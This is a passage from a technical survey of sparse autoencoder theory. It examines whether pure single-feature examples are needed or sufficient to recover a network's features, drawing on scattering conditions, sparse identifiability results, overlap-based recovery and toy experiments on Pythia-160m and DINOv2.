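*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes this stability to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same k-means centres as its atoms, so their dictionaries were identical before training, whereas the TopK runs began with different random atoms.

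To separate the two influences, Brzozowski and Chung removed the hull constraint but kept the shared start. They used DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits and activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160m. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, so lower values mean more stable dictionaries.

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160m: distance | Pythia-160m: variance explained |
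|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| Archetypal without the hull constraint, shared start | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

Removing the constraint made the dictionaries more stable and improved reconstruction. An ordinary TopK SAE with the same shared start gave identical results because the two designs are the same without the constraint.

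They also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160m from different random starts, this time measuring each atom's distance to its nearest counterpart in the other run. The distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The hull constraint therefore slowed convergence, although it was meant to encourage it.

The choice of metric also inflated the apparent stability. When activations have a large mean, the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction from the origin, so any two dictionaries built from them look similar. The average cosine between centres was 0.36 for Pythia-160m and 0.30 for DINOv2, and subtracting the mean reduced both to about zero. Fel and colleagues describe standardising their data, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation in the public code.

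The ablations cover one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search over training settings. They undermine stability as evidence for pure examples, but they are not evidence against them. Brzozowski and Chung centred their data, so the hull contained a short vector in every direction. Reconstruction on Pythia-160m therefore more likely fell from 91 to 76 percent because of the atoms' lengths or training difficulties than because directions were missing.

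### Contaminated atoms

Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason atoms built from data may be impure. In their model of parent and child features, they assume that the average of the data points nearest to a child's atom also contains the child's siblings. If a family has M children, and each child's atom has a unique part of length α, the atom then picks up about α/√M of contamination along the siblings' unique directions.

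This contamination makes it less attractive to code the children separately. With k active children and a cost of c per active latent, a single parent latent is now cheaper when

c > α²k(1 − k/M) / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and two of four children active, the threshold is 0.25, half its value with clean atoms. If the family has 100 children instead of four, the threshold is 0.49, almost the same as with clean atoms.

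Zhang and colleagues call this a heuristic, and it depends on the assumption about contamination. That assumption fails if the data include an input on which a child is active without its siblings, because an average can put all its weight on that input. Such inputs are common in their synthetic model, where each child is active independently with a probability of 0.3. In a family of eight, a given child is the only active one on about 2.5 percent of inputs. The hull constraint therefore causes contamination only when pure examples are missing.

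The archetypal SAE reportedly collapsed on real activations from Pythia-160m, with all the words in a family having the same strongest latent. Either contaminated atoms or a training failure could have caused this, and the result does not show which.

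## Are pure examples necessary, and would they be enough?

Pure examples are not necessary in principle, because several methods can recover features from inputs that are all mixtures, as long as the mixtures vary enough. But their guarantees require no more features than dimensions, very few active features per input, or nearly perfect reconstruction, so none yet covers a language model's activations. Pure examples would not be enough on their own either. In a toy experiment where three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, SAEs did not reliably find the true features.

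### Data that are spread widely enough

Codes without negative entries lie in the non-negative region of K-dimensional space. This region has an edge for each feature, where only that feature is active, and a face for each feature, where that feature is absent. Under separability, the data reach every edge. Fu and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, the sufficiently scattered condition, under which the cone of the codes only has to contain a certain round cone:

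Σ_j z_j ≥ √(K − 1) ‖z‖

With three or more features, this round cone touches every face of the region but none of its edges. A second, technical requirement rules out data that also fit inside a rotated copy of the region.

The round cone touches the face for feature i at the code where feature i is absent and all the other features are equally strong. The data must therefore include enough inputs that lack feature i, and these are far more common than inputs that contain only feature i. For example, suppose there are three features, and each input has one at strength 1, another at strength t and the third at zero. If all six arrangements occur, the condition holds whenever t is below ½, so it can hold even when the purest inputs have a purity score only just above 0.8.

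The requirement loosens as the number of features grows. With 768 features, it is met even if every input has 40 equally strong features, provided that all combinations of 40 occur. Each feature's purity score is then only 0.025. The analyst can no longer find the atoms among the data points, but can look for the smallest simplex that encloses the data.

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with 1,683 news articles on five topics. A standard topic model spread words about the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal over several topics. AnchorFree, a method that does not need anchor words, cleanly separated the scandal from a strike at General Motors, a space shuttle mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. The standard model has no recovery guarantee, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the weaker condition.

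*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) studies a network that reconstructs its input perfectly while keeping its weights and its non-negative activity small. It proves that each hidden neuron encodes at most one feature, and every feature has a neuron, if and only if the features are "tightly scattered". This means that the convex hull of the centred codes contains a particular ellipsoid and touches its boundary only in the directions of individual features. The ellipsoid's shape depends on the angles between the atoms and on the correlations between features. Earlier scattering conditions were sufficient but not necessary.

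In the simplest case, the atoms are perpendicular and the features are uncorrelated. The ellipsoid then extends from each feature's mean strength down to its minimum, so it touches the face where that feature is absent. If all features have the same mean, the ellipsoid seen from the empty input exactly fills the round cone of Fu and colleagues. The two conditions therefore require similar data, with inputs that lack each feature in many different combinations.

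Neither condition covers the case where the number of features, K, exceeds the number of dimensions, d. Fu and colleagues assume a full-rank dictionary with K no larger than d, and Dorrell and colleagues assume that K is smaller than d. Checking a scattering condition is also often NP-hard, even when the codes are known.

### Sparse mixtures

Sparsity can also replace pure examples. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) gives an example with three atoms in three dimensions and nine inputs, each of which mixes two atoms. Each input lies on one of the three planes spanned by two atoms, with four inputs on the first plane, three on the second and two on the third.

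Any rival dictionary would also have to cover the nine inputs with three planes. One of those planes must contain at least two of the first four inputs, and two inputs fix a plane, so it must be the first plane. The other two planes must then cover the next three inputs, so one of them contains at least two of these and must be the second plane. The last two inputs fix the third. The atoms lie where the planes meet, so they are fixed too, even though none of the nine inputs is pure. This argument fails with three inputs on each plane, and Cohen and Gillis construct such a case in which exactly two dictionaries fit.

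If a fixed share of each code's entries is zero, the number of inputs the general theorem requires grows only in proportion to K. However, K again cannot exceed d.

Two older results, by Aharon and colleagues and by Hillar and Sommer, require the dictionary's spark (the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent) to be more than twice the number of active features. Random atoms in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, so up to 384 features could be active even if K were in the thousands. But both results also require several inputs for every possible combination of active features. With 40 active features out of 4,096, the less demanding result would need about 10⁹⁸ inputs.

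In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) apply the spark condition to networks trained to classify inputs. If the labels depend on sparse variables through a projection that meets the condition, a large enough network keeps enough information to determine each sparse code uniquely. This explains why the codes are recoverable once the dictionary is known, but not how many inputs an analyst needs to find the dictionary.

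Their other main result is that in a network with exactly as many neurons as variables, each neuron encodes one variable if activations are non-negative and activity is as low as possible. The variables have exponential distributions, so all of them are above zero on practically every input. Exactly pure examples therefore never occur, although with unlimited data some inputs come arbitrarily close.

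### Recovery from overlaps

Two inputs that share exactly one feature can reveal it even if neither is pure. "Paris" in a news report and "Paris" in a recipe, for example, might share only the feature for the word. If there is no offset or error, the dot product of two inputs that share only feature i is

x · x′ = z_i z′_i + Σ z_j z′_l (D_j · D_l)

where the sum runs over all other pairs of active features. If the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the sum is small and the first term stands out.

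*A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) turns this into an algorithm that allows more atoms than dimensions. The algorithm links two inputs if the absolute value of their dot product exceeds a threshold. For each linked pair, it collects all inputs linked to both and checks whether more than 61/64 of random pairs from this collection are linked. If the original pair shares only "Paris", nearly every input in the collection contains "Paris", so the collection passes. If the pair shares two features, the collection includes inputs with only one or the other, and many of these are not linked to each other. When a collection passes, the algorithm estimates the atom as the direction that accounts for the largest share of the collection's total squared length.

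The guarantee requires nearly perpendicular atoms, strengths that average to zero and very few active features. The limit on active features grows with the fourth root of the dimension, so even under generous assumptions about the constants, 40 active features would require more than 10 million dimensions. Agarwal and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues independently developed a similar method, which allows more active features but requires more data.

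Although this guarantee is out of reach, the overlaps themselves are common. Suppose there are 4,096 equally frequent, independent features and an average of λ = 40 are active. The probability that two inputs containing feature i share nothing else is

(1 − (λ/K)²)^(K−1) ≈ e^(−λ²/K)

which is about 68 percent. The probability that either one is pure is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. With 200 active features out of 32,768, the chance of a single overlap is still about 30 percent.

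Frequent features make clean overlaps rarer. For instance, 105 features each active on 10 percent of inputs would cut the chance of a clean overlap to about a third. A feature active on every input, such as a signal for a token's position, cuts the chance to zero unless the analyst removes that feature first.

### Do different training runs agree?

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, uses overlaps to analyse when two SAEs trained on the same data learn the same dictionary and codes. The main theorem has four important conditions:

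- **Rich supports:** for every atom i, some pair of inputs has i as its only shared atom. For any two atoms i and j, there are also two inputs that share no atoms, one containing i and the other j.
- **Approximate restricted isometry:** (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code z that uses only atoms active on one or both of two observed inputs. For two atoms alone, this means that their cosine is at most δ in size.
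- **Diverse strengths:** the strengths of the active atoms vary enough to fill a region with positive volume, instead of always keeping the same proportions.
- **Small error:** both SAEs reconstruct every input closely.

The classical restricted isometry property has to hold for every combination of k atoms. With k = 40 and 4,096 atoms, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, far too many to check. The approximate version only concerns combinations that the SAE uses.

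In the proof, inputs with the same k active atoms span a k-dimensional subspace. The second SAE also reconstructs these inputs closely, so it must have k atoms that span almost the same subspace. If two sets of k active atoms in the first SAE share only atom i, their subspaces meet only along that atom. The corresponding subspaces in the second SAE must also meet along a single atom, which must point in nearly the same direction as atom i or nearly the opposite direction. As the reconstruction error goes to zero, the two dictionaries and their codes become identical, apart from the order and signs of the atoms.

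This argument also works for some features that can never have pure examples, such as colours when every input has one colour and one shape. Red circles and red squares share only the feature "red", so the plane containing the red circles and the plane containing the red squares meet along the direction for red, provided that the strengths of colour and shape vary independently. If every strength is always 1, the data do not satisfy the diversity condition, and many dictionaries fit equally well.

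The theorem proves that training runs agree, not that they recover the network's true features. Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim recovery. If the true dictionary and codes met the same conditions, they could take the place of the second SAE, and agreement would then imply recovery. But nobody can check whether they meet those conditions in a real network.

The theorem also permits only an extremely small error. Nelson and colleagues strengthened its diversity condition after an attempt to formalise the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, exposed a gap. In the repaired proof, the permitted error depends on the number of possible supports, and for 4,096 atoms and k = 40 it is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of the data's scale. The theorem therefore describes the limit of perfect reconstruction rather than the behaviour of existing SAEs.

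Experiments are a better guide to what happens at ordinary error levels. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents on synthetic data, on layer 12 of Pythia-160M and on DINOv2. They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with three variants. AbsTopK allows negative strengths, so one atom can replace an antipodal pair. The "identifiable SAE", or iSAE, adds a penalty that encourages approximate isometry, and its multi-step version also has a more powerful encoder. In the table, "atoms" is the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, ignoring sign. "Latents" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

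| SAE | Synthetic: atoms | Synthetic: latents | Pythia-160M: atoms | Pythia-160M: latents | DINOv2: atoms | DINOv2: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE, multi-step | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

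Each synthetic input had 40 active features with random strengths, yet the best SAEs agreed almost perfectly, so stable dictionaries do not need pure examples. The atoms in this synthetic data pointed in random directions, but when Nelson and colleagues drew them from clusters instead, the multi-step version still scored 0.932 for atoms and 0.873 for latents.

On real activations, runs of the same version agreed least with each other, although it had the smallest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions in different runs. The errors were also far larger than on synthetic data, so real activations may not fit a model with 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents.

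The atoms agreed more than the active latents did in every experiment. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with identical dictionaries can activate different latents on the same input, because several codes can produce the same vector. Even a stable dictionary therefore doesn't determine which inputs are pure.

### Features that always overlap

When a child feature implies its parent, neither pure examples nor overlaps between inputs can isolate the child's direction. If "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, no input contains "dog" alone, and any two inputs that contain "dog" also share "animal". Their overlap identifies the plane containing both directions, but not the direction of "dog" within it. "Animal" is easier to find, since an input about a dog and one about a cat may share nothing else.

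The remaining ambiguity is easy to write down. With z_a and z_d as the strengths of "animal" and "dog",

z_a D_a + z_d D_d = (z_a − c z_d) D_a + z_d (D_d + c D_a)

for any number c. The right-hand side replaces the "dog" atom with one that also contains some "animal" and adjusts the strength of "animal" to compensate. Non-negative strengths only rule out values of c that are larger than the smallest ratio of z_a to z_d in the data.

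If this ratio is always the same, setting c equal to it makes "animal" disappear from the code of every dog input. A sparsity penalty rewards this, which leads to feature absorption. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't solve the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

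### Differences between matched inputs

Comparing two inputs that differ in only one feature can separate a child from its parent. If only feature i changes, then

x′ − x = (z′_i − z_i) D_i + difference in error

Subtracting one input's activation from another's cancels the offset and every feature with the same strength in both inputs, including dense signals. A sentence about a dog and a matching sentence about an unspecified animal both activate "animal", so their difference can isolate "dog". The analyst therefore needs two inputs that differ in only one feature, rather than an input that activates only one feature.

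Researchers already use pairs of prompts that differ in one concept to find directions for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. This requires knowing the concept in advance and changing nothing else. The second condition is hard to guarantee, because a new word may also change the grammar, the tone or the strength of the parent feature. Random pairs would not work, since two unrelated inputs with 40 active features each would differ in about 80 features. Subtracting one input from the other also increases the error. If the errors in the two inputs are independent, the difference has twice the average squared error of a single input.

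In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) show that several unknown concepts may change at once. Their example changes three of five concepts, turning "pretty pink round matte frame" into "ugly grey round metallic frame". They train an autoencoder on the differences between such pairs and limit the average number of concepts it can use.

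Their theorem requires that for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes to every other concept. Three concepts meet this requirement if some pairs change the first and second, others the first and third, and others the second and third, even though no pair isolates a single concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, and the limit on concepts must match the true average number of changes. Under these conditions, the autoencoder recovers every changing concept, but not the concepts' order or scale. Two concepts that always change together remain mixed.

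This approach avoids part of the problem of superposition. The concepts that change in any of the pairs cannot outnumber the dimensions, but the network can represent any number of other concepts, because concepts that don't change cancel out. An analyst could therefore study a few hundred features at a time in a network that represents many thousands. Joshi and colleagues also tested the method on the final activations of language models and report that it recovered concepts in several datasets, often better than ordinary SAEs did.

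Differences between activations cannot always recover each feature's direction. If every input has exactly one colour at strength 1, no pair of inputs changes one colour alone. Replacing red with blue produces D_blue − D_red, so the analyst can learn how the colours' directions differ from one another, but not each colour's own direction.

### Guarantees that need nearly pure data

The best-known recovery guarantee for SAEs depends on pure examples. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cui and colleagues, studies a simple SAE with no biases or sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights. This SAE generally fails to recover the true feature strengths, even when its atoms are correct.

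In one example, three features have the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features mostly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The encoder computes the dot product of this vector with each atom and replaces negative results with zero:

| Feature | True strength | SAE's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 |

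The weakest feature now looks like the strongest, and its purity score rises from 0.13 under the true code to 0.86 under the estimated one. An analyst could therefore mistake a mixture of three features for a nearly pure example of one. In a second example, three atoms are 120 degrees apart and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The estimated code is (0.3, 0, 0), which looks exactly pure, and only the reconstruction error shows that the example is a mixture.

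Cui and colleagues prove that the true atoms are optimal, and the recovered strengths correct, as the probability that any given feature is active goes to zero. In that limit, almost every input that contains a feature contains only one, so features cannot cancel each other. For 99 percent of non-empty inputs to contain a single feature, the average number of active features per input would have to be about 0.02, so only one input in 50 would contain any feature. Estimates of this average for language models range from tens to hundreds.

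The theorem also assumes that no two atoms are less than 90 degrees apart. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can satisfy this. The limit is 1,536 in 768 dimensions, so a dictionary of 4,096 atoms can't meet the assumption. The result explains why pure data are easy for this kind of SAE, but it doesn't prove that other methods need them. For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight to the dimensions that mix the most features, which improved recovery in their experiments.

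According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a wider dictionary only supplies candidate directions, and identifying them as the model's features requires assumptions about how the data are generated. Dorrell likewise describes recent recovery results for SAEs as counterparts of older dictionary-learning theory because they depend on specific assumptions about the data.

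### Guarantees for a few features per input

Other assumptions allow several active features per input. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that features are identifiable, even when they outnumber the dimensions, if the codes are non-negative and each input has at most a small, fixed number of active features. The atoms must also be nearly perpendicular, and when one feature is active, the chance that any other given feature is also active must be far below 1/√K. Another valid dictionary can then split a feature into several similar atoms, but it cannot mix unrelated features.

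With 4,096 features, the threshold of 1/√K is about 1.6 percent. If features were independent and 40 were active on average, a given feature would be active about 1.0 percent of the time that another is, which is not far below the threshold. A single dense latent, active on more than 10 percent of tokens, exceeds the threshold, and so does any parent feature that is active whenever its child is.

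Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active features per input. Their SAE recovered most features when they rarely occurred together, but recovery fell sharply as the rate of co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 percent. Three equally strong features each have a purity score of one third, so this SAE succeeded without anything close to pure examples.

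They also prove that a simplified version of their training method, which adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent fires at a chosen frequency, recovers every feature. The proof assumes random feature directions and similar frequencies for all features, and it requires a very wide SAE. If there are K features and s of them are active with equal strength, the SAE needs at least about K^(1 + s/2) latents. For 256 features and s = 3, this is over a million latents, although 2,048 were enough in the experiment. For 4,096 features and s = 40, it is about 10⁷⁶. Features that are sometimes much stronger than the others active with them need far fewer latents. Recovery is therefore easier when inputs are closer to pure, although the theory does not require such inputs.

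### An experiment with one-feature inputs

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether frequent pure examples are enough. They used two pairs of features, which one can think of as two colours and two shapes. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions and placed the two features in each pair in opposite directions, so the colours lay along one axis and the shapes along the other.

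At first, every input had one colour and one shape. SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned atoms for combinations such as "red circle", which lay diagonally between the colour and shape axes. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the sparsity penalty did not reliably help. Anders and colleagues also penalised similar atoms, but this did not help because the combined atoms are the true ones rotated by 45 degrees, with the same angles between them.

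They then made 75 percent of inputs contain only one feature. Each feature appeared alone on 18.75 percent of inputs, and each of the four combinations appeared on 6.25 percent, so the data easily satisfied separability. More SAEs found the true features than before, but many still did not, and no training setting worked consistently.

Anders and colleagues attribute the combined atoms to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when an SAE merges features that occur together. For a colour and a shape that both have strength 1, using one diagonal atom lowers the penalty from 2 to √2. For an input with only one feature, the combined dictionary needs two diagonal atoms, which raises the penalty from 1 to √2. The penalty therefore favours combined atoms when the features usually occur together and single-feature atoms when they usually occur alone.

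The average penalties below assume perpendicular axes and perfect reconstruction, which both dictionaries can achieve. Independent strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1.

| Inputs | True atoms | Combined atoms |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations, both strengths 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| All combinations, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The penalty explains why SAEs learn combined atoms when every input is a combination. But with 75 percent single features, the true atoms have the lower penalty, so something else must explain the remaining failures. Training may settle on a worse solution, or the small network's directions may differ from the ideal arrangement. SAEs also learned combined atoms more cleanly when strengths were independent, even though those atoms have a much smaller advantage in that case. The penalty cannot explain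 this result, which Anders and colleagues also found strange.

This toy problem is unusually hard in one respect, because it has as many combinations as features. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 100 combinations but only 20 features, so each combination would be much rarer than the features in it. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to find the true features in such cases, but did not test this.

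The data could still have contained the necessary information despite these failures. A search for extreme rays would fail because of the opposite directions. But when strengths are independent, combinations point in many directions, while single-feature inputs lie on just four rays. Counting the inputs that point in each direction would therefore reveal four sharp peaks, one for each feature. This method needs many nearly noiseless pure examples of every feature, whereas separability guarantees only one per feature.
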